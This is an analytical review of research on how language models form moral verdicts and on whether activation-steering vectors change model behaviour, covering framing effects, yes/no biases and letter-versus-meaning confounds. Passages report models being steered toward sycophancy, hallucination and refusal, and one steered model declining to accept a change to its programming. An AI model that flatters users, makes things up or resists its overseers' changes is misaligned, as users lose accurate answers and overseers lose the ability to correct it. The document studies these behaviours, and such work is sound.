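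Moral systems that have distinct directions inside a model may still overlap in their effects. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 open models and six moral systems, including duty-based and utilitarian ethics. Each system had its own direction, but the directions could substitute for one another when the researchers intervened on the model. A direction that a probe finds for one moral system may therefore work partly by making the model more approving in general.

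### Two logits, nine answers

Steering raised Qwen's accuracy on Shi's main test from 0.613 to 0.650, or from 147 to 156 correct answers out of 240.

Shifts of about two logits changed so few verdicts because most verdicts were not close. On 59 per cent of the items, the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1. If "unacceptable" had the remaining probability, the logit differences on those items were below −2.2, and a shift of +2 would leave them all negative.

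Eight of the nine additional right answers came from consequence questions about acceptable acts, where the model improved from 11 out of 60 to 19. The right answer to these questions is always "acceptable", so anything that makes the model more likely to answer that way improves its score. The gain is therefore weak evidence of better moral reasoning, especially since Shi does not report accuracy under the random vectors.

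Ten specially written pairs of questions show the same thing on a smaller scale. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of medicine and two patients, a child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Giving it to the older patient is acceptable in the rule question, which emphasizes first come, first served, and unacceptable in the consequence question, which emphasizes the extra years the child would live. Steering at +60 corrected three answers to the rule questions, raising the score from four out of ten to seven. It changed none of the answers to the consequence questions, which stayed at eight out of ten, although their average logit difference rose by 2.61.

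Shi argues that a general push toward "acceptable" would have changed answers in both groups. But Shi also suggests that the model was already too confident on the consequence questions for its answers to change. If so, a general push would produce this same pattern, because it would change only answers close to the threshold.

### New wording

The probe for question type classified every item in the main test correctly, but that test used the same question templates as the training data. Shi therefore wrote 32 items with new phrasing and compared the probe with three simpler methods. Two learned from the words and word pairs in the training questions, and the third used a hand-made list of keywords that signal a rule or a consequence.

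| Method | Main test | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| Single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Words and word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Probe at layer 10 | 1.000 | 0.594 |

The probe got 19 of the 32 new items right, and the keyword list got 24. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five, so the perfect score on the main test is weak evidence that the probe found a general representation of moral reasoning. Shi also trained the probe on three sources at a time and tested it on the fourth. It scored at least 0.90 on three of the four sources, but 0.517 on the one where both kinds of question begin with the same phrase. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of a moral question.

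### Steering a moral stance at the last token

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, studied much smaller shifts. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally", and calculated how the MLP outputs at the last token differed within each pair. They then added a scaled version of this difference while the model processed the first sentence, and measured how the logits of permissive words such as "acceptable" changed relative to those of restrictive words such as "wrong".

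A shift counted as a success if it went in the expected direction and exceeded 0.078 logits. That threshold came from neutral sentences about topics such as the weather, where 95 per cent of shifts were smaller. At the best steering strength, 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1 per cent) succeeded. A shift of 0.078 logits multiplies the odds by 1.08, which would move an evenly balanced answer from 50 to 52 per cent. A success therefore need not change a verdict, and 253 of the sentences already had a permissive answer before steering. The paper gives 278 both as the number of sentences that moved in the permissive direction and as the number with a permissive answer afterwards, so it isn't clear how many answers changed.

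Liga and Yu also report that steering only five neurons in late layers produced what they call flips on all 284 pairs. They halved the threshold for this test, so a flip is any shift above 0.039 logits, enough to move a balanced answer from 50 per cent to 51. They had also tested each neuron beforehand and reversed its sign if it pushed the wrong way, which largely guaranteed shifts in the intended direction. They acknowledge choosing the steering strength on the same pairs they reported, and they did not compare their vectors with random ones. The experiment shows that a few neurons can reliably move the logit difference by a tiny amount, but not that they can turn "wrong" into "acceptable".

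## Does a shift between framings mean that the moral judgment has changed?

A model's logit difference may change under a new framing because the new version contains a reason to judge the act differently. Someone who condemns smuggling an illegal medicine for a stranger may reasonably hesitate if the patient is the smuggler's own child. But if the two versions differ only in wording, a shift is an inconsistency. The sympathetic and condemning dilemmas in *Decoded but Unused* mix these cases, since some pairs differ in their facts as well as their tone, but other experiments separate them.

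### Framings that add a reason

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 302 of Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios in up to three ways, keeping the same two actions to choose from. The consequentialist version states the harm that breaking a moral rule would prevent, the emotional version vividly describes the victims' suffering, and the relational version replaces strangers with family or other people close to the decision-maker. Sauter and Schirmer gave each version to 22 instruction-tuned models sixty times and counted how often the models chose to break the rule.

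In the original scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. The rewritten versions made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the consequentialist versions had the largest average effect.

People's answers also shift with the framing. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, where each person saw only one version of a scenario, willingness to break the rule rose by 12.2 points in the relational versions, 10.5 in the emotional ones and 8.3 in the consequentialist ones. Most models, by contrast, shifted most in the consequentialist versions. Models that agreed with people on the original scenarios did not necessarily shift on the same scenarios as people did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the originals, and its shifts correlated with theirs at between 0.28 and 0.50, depending on the type of version. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B,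 an older open model, agreed on only 35 per cent, but its correlations were 0.52 for the consequentialist versions and 0.61 for the emotional ones. All these correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 20 scenarios.

The human results don't settle whether the shifts are reasonable, because a strict utilitarian would say that people who break a rule only for their own family are biased. I find the relational shifts the easiest to defend as changes of judgment, because those versions change a fact that many moral views consider relevant. The emotional versions mostly make known suffering more vivid. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant additions as a control, so some of the 5 to 15 points might come from adding text of any kind.

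They conclude that a model's sensitivity to context does not depend on how closely it followed the rules to begin with. That holds when sensitivity is measured in percentage points, but it may not hold in logits. The same percentage-point rise in rule-breaking is a larger shift in logits for a model that rarely broke the rules at first, so the more rule-abiding model could be more sensitive by that measure.

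### Questions that should get opposite answers

Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses these questions to illustrate a finding from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). Language models often answer "no" to both, although you must either leave or stay.

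The study compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with human participants. 404 Media reports that on everyday dilemmas modelled on posts to a Reddit advice forum, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that two other experiments, with 285 and 474 participants, found the same bias in the models on more traditional dilemmas.

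A fourth experiment compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chat-tuned version had a strong yes-no bias, but the base version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Cheung and colleagues suspect that training models to be good chatbots introduces or amplifies the bias. But Bhatt and Ivanova found that tuned models were usually less biased than base models on questions with known answers, so the effect of tuning probably depends on the type of yes-or-no question. The base model's lack of bias is also weak evidence that its judgments are coherent, because a model that answers at random has no yes-no bias either.

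Some pairs of framings differ in more than wording but may not add a new moral reason. When the altruistic option meant taking action, the models chose it about half the time, but when it meant carrying on as before, they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time. People chose it about half the time in both cases. Whether the models were inconsistent depends on whether failing to help differs morally from actively doing harm, which philosophers dispute.

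Changing the labels is a clearer case, because it adds nothing morally relevant. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' responses were highly sensitive even to replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about the models' moral judgments are therefore invalid.

### Separating the word from the verdict

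A model that answers "no" to both questions may favour the word "no", the option printed last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, all three tendencies lead to the same answer. Huang separated them in a larger experiment using twenty established moral dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing one person to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one action does the most good by a simple count of harms and benefits, and the other follows a moral rule.

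The experiment tested ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families with different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million separate requests. The main analysis excludes two dilemmas about veterinary care that triggered refusals in some models, which leaves 18. Huang counted the answers, so the results below are choice frequencies, not logits.

Each basic pair of questions differs in one word: "Do you approve" of the cost-benefit course, or "Do you oppose" it? A consistent model that approves 70 per cent of the time should oppose 30 per cent of the time, so its two shares of "yes" should add up to 1. The apparent bias is the departure from that sum:

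apparent bias = P(yes to "approve") + P(yes to "oppose") − 1

A model that always answers "no" has a bias of −1, and one that always answers "yes" has a bias of +1. Huang asked each pair twice, once with "yes or no" at the end and once with "no or yes". The word term, which doesn't depend on the order, is half the sum of the two biases, and the position term is half their difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 with "yes" printed first, and answered "yes" to fewer than one question in twenty. The word term was −0.70 and the position term −0.21, which implies a bias of −0.49 with "no" printed first. Many of its replies were hard to decode, so these figures come from only 736 of the 1,728 planned blocks of questions. The bias is almost certainly towards "no", but its exact size is less certain.

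The word term still combines a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for affirming. To separate these, Huang replaced the words with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no, and independently varied the verb, which letter meant yes, and which option came first. Averaging over all eight combinations cancels the model's stance and its preferences for a letter and a position. This leaves verdict attachment, a preference for affirming regardless of the question's content.

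For Sonnet 4.5 this was only +0.04, not clearly different from zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning switched off, gave the opposite result. Its apparent bias was only −0.08, so an ordinary test with reversed questions would have revealed almost no problem, but its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of all. The percentages below are the shares of Luna's answers that meant yes, calculated from the published components.

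| Question | "A" means yes | "B" means yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 53% | 62% | 57% |
| Do you oppose? | 78% | 92% | 85% |

Luna approved of the cost-benefit course 57 per cent of the time and opposed it 85 per cent of the time. These rates add up to 142 per cent, and the 42 points above 100 are the verdict attachment.

The apparent bias may be small because an equally strong aversion to the word "yes" hides the attachment in ordinary questions. Or the letters may create the attachment, perhaps because the model has to translate its verdict into a code. The attachment also appeared with other labels, such as "1" and "2" or "+" and "−", but those require translation too.

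The results also depend on the choice of verb. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.13, which was not clearly different from zero, and a word term of −0.29 toward "no" appeared. Luna's +0.42 therefore applies to that model with those two verbs and doesn't show a general tendency to agree. Sonnet 4.5's tendency toward "no" grew from −0.70 to −0.85 under the same rewriting.

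A neutral person could truthfully say that they neither approve nor oppose, so two "no" answers are not always a contradiction. Neutrality is probably not the main explanation for Sonnet 4.5's answers, because its tendency to answer "no" should then have persisted when the answer options were changed to letters. The models also nearly always chose a side when they could answer in their own words.

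Reasoning reduced some biases but did not remove them all. It moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.32 at low reasoning effort and +0.22 at high effort, but measuring only its apparent bias would have missed this improvement, because the apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09.

### How decisiveness enlarges a shift

Huang also fitted a model of how a stance becomes an answer. It has three quantities. The stance θ runs from −1, strongly for the moral rule, to +1, strongly for the cost-benefit course. The offset m is how far a form of the question pushes the answer, measured on the same scale as the stance. The width s describes how gradually answers change as the stance changes, so a decisive model has a small s. The probability of choosing the cost-benefit course is:

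p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

The plus sign applies when the form of the question favours that course, and the minus sign when it works against it. This is the logistic function that converts a logit difference into a two-answer probability, so the expression (θ ± m) / s plays the part of the logit difference. Subtracting one form from the other gives the shift:

shift = (θ + m) / s − (θ − m) / s = 2m / s

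The stance cancels out. An offset of 0.1 produces a shift of 4 logits if s is 0.05, but only 0.4 logits if s is 0.5. Both models are equally susceptible to the form of the question, yet one shifts ten times as far because it is more decisive. Saturation can then hide the larger shift:

| Width s | Stance θ | Probability, unfavourable form | Probability, favourable form | Rise in probability | Shift in logits |
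|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.999994 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

The decisive model looks extremely sensitive to framing on a dilemma where its stance is 0 and unaffected by it on one where its stance is 0.5, although the offset is the same. The less decisive model looks mildly sensitive on both. Neither probabilities nor logits alone give the offset.

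The fitted widths ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, so the same offset could produce shifts that differ by a factor of about thirty between configurations. This is a serious problem for ranking models by their average shift in logits. Differences in decisiveness alone could produce the fivefold range of average shifts among the ten models in *Decoded but Unused*.

A real change of stance can produce the same shift as an offset. If a framing moves the stance from −0.1 to +0.1 and s is 0.05, the logit difference rises by 4. It rises by the same amount if the stance stays at 0 and the form of the question adds an offset of −0.1 under one framing and +0.1 under the other. A logit difference from one yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish these explanations, so a researcher would have to measure the stance in another way under each framing, such as by asking the model for ratings. If the ratings move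 as much as the shift implies, the judgment has probably changed. If they stay the same, the change is more likely to be in how the model turns the judgment into an answer.

Ratings would also help estimate s. In this model, plotting the logit difference against the stance for many dilemmas gives a line with slope 1/s. Multiplying half the shift by s then gives the offset.

Actual logits were available for two open models. At temperature 1, the frequencies of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B's answers matched the probabilities from its logits almost exactly, and those of Qwen3.6-35B matched fairly closely. The fitted widths were about 0.30 and 0.27, and they fell to 0.13 and 0.15 with reasoning switched on. Decisiveness therefore depends on more than the sampling temperature. Because the widths roughly halved, reasoning could roughly double a model's shift in logits even if its offset stayed the same.

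### When a small bias is not robustness

Three configurations had small apparent biases for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near its point of indecision on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so any offset should have been easy to see. Its fitted offset for the word was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. This is good evidence against a large offset, but it doesn't exclude a moderate one.

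Gemini 3 Flash was near indecision on only three dilemmas. In the fit, its small bias comes from saturation and from two opposing offsets, one toward "no" and one toward the first option. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive, with s at 0.03, that the data hardly constrain its offset. Huang calls this case unresolved.

The formula predicts average biases better than biases on single dilemmas. Before looking at Claude Haiku 4.5's yes-or-no answers to ten new dilemmas, Huang predicted its average biases from its ratings of those dilemmas and the earlier fit. The word term was −0.49 (predicted −0.44) and the position term was −0.32 (predicted −0.37). But the correlations between predicted and observed biases on single dilemmas were only 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the old average would have worked better. The formula also assumes that the two forms push equally hard in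 opposite directions, which may not be true of two stories about one event. I would use it to explain why shifts are hard to compare, but not to calculate an exact offset from one prompt.

### Measuring the stance without a yes or no

Huang tried three ways to recover a stance that depends less on the form of the answer. In the first, the models rated how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 versions of the question with different scales, wordings and directions. The stance is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus that of the alternative. Estimates from different versions typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to +1, while the biases in yes-or-no answers reached about 0.9.

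Asking the yes-or-no question with both "approve" and "oppose" gives a second estimate, the average probability of choosing the cost-benefit course across the two wordings. As with swapped letters, a very strong bias toward "yes" or "no" brings this average close to one half, whatever the model's stance.

For the third, the models wrote in their own words what they would do, and another model classified each reply as favouring the cost-benefit course, favouring the rule or making no clear commitment. Two classifiers from different model families both found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one classifier found a clear decision and the other did not. Reversing the order of the options given to the classifier changed none of 2,257 decisions.

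Huang reviewed 120 difficult cases without seeing the classifiers' labels and reached a similar result. Huang almost always agreed with the classifiers about which side a reply took, but agreed less often about whether it took a side, in 88 per cent of cases with one classifier and 78 per cent with the other.

High agreement between classifiers shows that the replies were easy to classify, not that they expressed settled judgments. A better test is whether the classified replies match other measures. Across dilemmas, their median correlation was 0.87 with the ratings and the same with the balanced forms. These correlations are strong, but they mainly measure whether a model ranks the dilemmas similarly on each measure, so a bias that moved every answer equally would not lower them.

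Huang never changed the stories, which is the experiment's largest limitation for research on framing. Free-text answers remove any bias toward the words "yes" or "no", but a sympathetic narrator could still influence them. The experiment also covers only twenty dilemmas, which may appear in the models' training data, and companies can change hosted models between tests. An extension would collect ratings and free-text decisions for both a sympathetic and a condemning version of each story.

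A model's stance can be stable and still differ from that of other models. Gemini 3 Flash favoured sacrificing people in several dilemmas where the other models opposed it. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, its stance was +0.99, while the other frontier models averaged −0.67. Its ratings were consistent across versions, and its free-text decisions agreed with them. Consistent answers help to establish what a model's judgment is, but not whether that judgment is good.

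### Steady under reordering, pliable under reframing

Training can make a model less sensitive to the order of the options without making it less sensitive to the user's account of events. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments for each dilemma, compared them in pairs and received a reward for those it judged best.

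| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Right moral chosen for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The top row covers 680 ambiguous scenarios, and the next two use everyday requests for advice. After training, swapping the options changed the model's verdict less than half as often, but the model accepted the user's framing more often. It still sided with whoever told the story in 44 per cent of cases, even when it was given the same conflict from both sides.

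Putting four examples in the prompt, without any training, had a more extreme effect. Changes under reordering fell to 2.1 per cent, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0 per cent. Siding with both narrators fell to 26.8 per cent, so the two measures of pliability moved in opposite directions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model under pressure to reach a verdict may adopt the premise in the prompt because it is the nearest one available.

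Models rather than people judged whether a reply accepted the framing. A larger Gemma 4 model confirmed the rise after training, measuring it at 4.3 percentage points, but it often disagreed with the smaller judge about individual replies. The results for narrators and fables did not rely on a judge model. All of these results come from one small model, with one training run for each method.

The improvement under reordering may not mean that order affects the model less. Suppose a model has no position bias, a stance of 0.3 and a width of 0.3. Under Huang's formula, it chooses the side it favours about 73 per cent of the time, so two independently sampled answers differ in about 39 per cent of pairs. If training reduces only the width, to 0.1, they differ in about 9 per cent. The model would then appear much less sensitive to swapping the options, even though their order had no effect before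 or after training.

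## Can logit differences show that steering has changed a model's behaviour?

Researchers often judge a steering vector by how far it shifts the logit difference between two answer options, one that shows the intended behaviour and one that doesn't. This takes little compute and doesn't require a judge to read the model's replies. But it measures only a change in the scores of two letters or words, and experiments from 2026 found that the shift can be large when the model's written answers stay the same and absent when they change.

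### From one question to a slope

In a typical test item, a model can have 100 dollars after a week, option A, or 10 dollars right now, option B. If the behaviour under study is short-sightedness, B is the matching option. The model's propensity on this item is the logit of the matching option's label minus the logit of the other label:

propensity = z(matching) − z(non-matching)

The most common steering method in this research is contrastive activation addition. For each of a few hundred questions, the researcher records the model's internal activity once with the answer that matches the behaviour filled in and once with the other answer, then subtracts the second from the first. The average of these differences is the steering vector. The researcher multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the model's internal activity. A negative strength should push the model away from the behaviour.

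The steering effect on an item is its propensity with steering minus its propensity without. Items with a negative effect under a positive strength are anti-steerable, because the vector pushes them the wrong way. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits the mean propensity at each strength. Here are four invented items at three strengths:

| Item | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength +1 | Effect at +1 |
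|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +1 | +4 | +3 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | +1 | +2 | +5 | +3 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Mean | −1 | +0.25 | +1.5 | +1.25 |

Because the three strengths average zero, the slope is the sum of each strength times its mean propensity, divided by the sum of the squared strengths:

steerability = (−1 × −1 + 0 × 0.25 + 1 × 1.5) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 1.25

So each unit of strength adds 1.25 logits on average. But item 4 moves the wrong way, so a quarter of the items are anti-steerable. A strength of +1 changes the preferred answer only on item 2. The slope also does not depend on the mean at strength 0. If that mean had been +1.4, the slope would still be 1.25, but a strength of +1 would have added almost nothing to the unsteered model's propensity.

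### The case for trusting the letters

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues proposed this slope as a summary of steering. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 sets of questions about traits such as sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and willingness to accept new goals. Earlier work had used the two-answer probability, but they expected the logit difference to respond more linearly to changes in the model's activity.

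They had two reasons to believe that the letters were informative. "A" and "B" consistently had the two highest logits, so ignoring other tokens lost little information. Earlier research had also found that when a reply began with one of the letters, the rest of it usually agreed with that option. I find this convincing for replies to multiple-choice questions, but it is much weaker evidence about replies to questions without options, where the model never has to give a letter.

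Even when measured by logit differences, the effects of steering varied widely between items in every set, and in several sets almost half the items were anti-steerable. Part of the variation came from the labels. Some vectors worked better when the matching option was A and others when it was B, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built the vectors. They call this steerability bias. Because it affects the shift itself, it doesn't cancel out of the steering effect as a constant response bias does, and the corrections for response bias don't remove it.

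In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the differences in activity that go into each vector, one from every training question. Across 36 question sets of the same kind in Llama-2-7B, vectors had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable items when these differences pointed in similar directions. They also worked better when matching and non-matching activity overlapped little along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

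The letters may also contribute in a simpler way. If B is the matching answer on half the questions, the part of each difference that separates "B" from "A" points one way in half the pairs and the opposite way in the rest. This part cancels in the average but lowers the agreement between pairs, most of all when the model's response to the behaviour itself is weak. Braun did not test this. He also measured success by the same logit differences, so the thesis explains when steering reliably shifts the labels' logits, but not when it changes what a model writes.

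### Does the vector move the behaviour or the letter?

Remapping the labels can separate the two. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of behaviour that is taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They built their vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant.

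Suppose a vector was built to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" using prompts in which A meant taboo and C meant expected. In the test prompt, A means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the vector changes the model's judgment, A's logit should rise relative to B's. If it only changes which letter the model favours, C's logit should rise relative to A's, even though this now moves the model from "expected" to "normal".

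The table shows the average shift in logit difference for four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. The letter effect is the part of the shift that stays with the original letters, and the meaning effect is the part that moves with the labels to their new positions.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
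|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The shift of 4.63 with the original labels looks like a strong change of judgment, but most of it appears to come from the letters. With new labels, the letters still shift by 3 logits or more, while the meaning effect ranges from −0.97 to 2.18. Every meaning appears equally often with every letter across the six arrangements, so averaging each column over them separates the two effects if the effects add. The averages are 3.60 for the letters and 1.02 for the meanings. Their sum, 4.62, is almost exactly the original shift, so by this estimate the letters account for about 78 per cent of it.

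Because each letter kept its place in the list in that test, Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. In all four models, the vectors' effect depended more on the identifier (first, second or third in its own set) than on the row. This effect was smaller with unfamiliar identifiers. In Mistral-7B it was 4.68 with A, B and C, 0.97 with X, Y and Z, and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception to the main result, because its average effect was larger for meaning (2.20) than for identifiers (1.55).

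Most of the letter effect came from a small part of each vector, the part along the directions in which a small change in the model's activity most alters the letters' logits. This part had 15 per cent of the vector's squared length but produced 96 per cent of the letter effect. When the team instead built the vectors from activity at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options, the letter effect almost vanished. But the meaning effect stayed close to zero, so avoiding the letters did not by itself produce a vector for the judgment.

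The problem seems to be most serious for vectors that come from late layers and one fixed set of labels, so it may not apply equally to earlier steering results. Gao and colleagues took these vectors from prompts with fixed labels and added them about three quarters of the way through the layers, whereas Tan and colleagues balanced their labels and steered Llama at layer 13 of 32. When Gao and colleagues steered halfway through the layers, the order reversed, and the meaning effect was about twice the letter effect. The meaning effect was also larger on a second set of social judgments, where they steered three of the four models near the middle, although the task and prompts differed too. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was again larger on average, with Qwen again an exception.

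Gao and colleagues balanced the labels by averaging vectors from all six arrangements and rescaling the result to the original length. The balanced vector produced a smaller shift than the unbalanced one on the original A, B, C test (1.26 against 4.62), but it did better, with a larger shift, when the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" (3.91 against 2.85). A researcher who chose between the two by the original test would therefore have picked the vector that did worse when the models answered in words.

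A vector that follows meaning can still push every answer toward "expected" without improving the model's ability to distinguish what is expected in different contexts. Gao and colleagues also compared pairs of contexts for the same behaviour, such as the chef's and the engineer's, and found that neither vector helped the models give the higher rank to the context where the behaviour was more acceptable. Similarly, Shi's steering mostly helped on questions whose right answer was "acceptable".

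### When the model writes its own answer

Choosing an option that refuses a request is different from refusing it, so the most direct way to check a steered model's behaviour is to remove the options. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama-2-7B to accept changes to its programming. When asked to authorise a more formal tone, the steered model chose "(A) Yes, I authorize this change". When the options were removed, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This is one example, but the same vector also failed to make prewritten compliant replies more likely on 50 open-ended prompts.

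Generated text can also fail to show a real shift. Pres and colleagues steered the model toward short-sightedness and had it complete a sentence about taking a new car now or a better one in a year. The completion still favoured waiting, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 as the next word, so another random draw could easily have gone the other way. Without steering, "latter" had a probability of 0.31 and "immediate" at most about 0.004. The vector had shifted the logit difference between the two words by more than 4.

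Gao and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on a larger scale, using published vectors for hallucination (making things up), refusal and sycophancy in Llama-2-Chat. Three AI judges scored 918 written replies from 0 to 10 for the relevant behaviour. On a sample of 180 replies, the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with those of human raters who did not know which replies came from a steered model.

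| Behaviour | A/B shift, 7B | A/B shift, 13B | Written replies, 7B | Written replies, 13B | Written replies, reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +2.82 | +3.81 | +0.29 | +2.72 | +1.60 |
| Refusal | +2.80 | +3.76 | −0.36 | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 | −0.66 | +1.74 | +0.49 | +1.11 |

By the A/B measure, the refusal vector was as strong as the hallucination vector, and the sycophancy vector did nothing useful. In written replies, refusal did not rise and sycophancy did. The averages hide a further difference between the models. Only the larger model clearly hallucinated more, and only the smaller one was clearly more sycophantic. (The two hallucination figures average 1.51 rather than the reported 1.60, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

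The refusal vector probably failed because it makes the model favour one prewritten answer over another, while the replies the model would write by itself resemble neither. If so, the A/B test measures a real preference, but between two texts that the model was not going to produce. The option letters do not explain the failure. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the refusal and hallucination vectors kept between 94 and 110 per cent of their effect, so they followed the content of the options. Weak steering does not explain it either, since the written replies used twice the strength of the A/B test.

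The two tests do sometimes agree. The original evaluation of contrastive activation addition, as Braun recounts, found sizeable effects both in multiple-choice answers and in written replies scored by GPT-4. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven behaviours in four models. In multiple-choice tests, the vectors' effects on new questions were almost the same as on the questions used to choose the settings, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Raj then had an AI judge score written replies from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours:

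| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering increased and decreased sycophancy as intended. It reduced refusal but did not increase it, and hallucination rose slightly in both steering directions, which looks more like general disruption than control. The sample was small (24 prompts per behaviour), and Raj did not check the judge against human ratings.

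Both studies found that steering toward sycophancy made written replies more sycophantic and that steering toward refusal did not make models refuse more. But the multiple-choice test predicted the sycophancy result only in Raj's study. Success on a multiple-choice test is therefore some evidence that a vector will work in free text, but it can't replace a test in free text, and a vector that fails the multiple-choice test may still work there.

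### Steering answers rather than concepts

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the more radical argument that vectors that supposedly represent correctness or safety may mostly track which answer the model already gives a higher probability. It calls the set of all texts that give the same answer an answer basin, and their total probability the basin's mass. Suppose a model would reply "No" with probability 0.20, "That would be wrong" with 0.15, "I can't agree" with 0.05 and "Yes" with 0.30. The word "Yes" is more probable than the word "No", but the negative answer has the greater mass, at 0.40. When a prompt allows only one label for each answer, each label's probability is its answer's mass, so the logit difference between the labels also compares the masses.

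Yu and colleagues propose that positive steering along such a direction gives the larger gain to whichever answer started with more probability. A logit difference of +2 in favour of the correct answer might grow to +3, while a difference of −2 might become −3, much as lowering the temperature would do. Anti-steerable items would then be those on which the unwanted answer was already ahead.

They tested this in the base version of Gemma-3-4B, on questions about social bias and about safety. They built one vector for each set by averaging the difference between correct and wrong answers. At the same strength, the same vector favoured whichever answer started with more probability, even when that answer was wrong. A vector for correctness should have helped the correct answer regardless of which answer started with more.

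Their probe results support the same conclusion. They trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one with more mass. On a set of science questions, such a probe in Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for choosing the answer with the highest average log probability per token. The probe presumably succeeded because the correct answer usually has the most mass. They trained other probes on accurately labelled pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the wrong one had more mass. These probes did worse than the log-probability method in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

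This is good evidence that mass can be mistaken for correctness when the two usually go together. It is weaker evidence for the paper's subtitle, *We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts*, because the reversal under steering comes from one small model and two sets of questions, mostly with fixed answer options. The rule also can't hold for every steering vector. A vector that only enlarged existing leads would never change which answer comes first, but Shi's steering changed some verdicts. Gao and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with this rule. With the original labels, their vectors shifted every test pair toward the target letter, presumably including many on which that letter had started behind.

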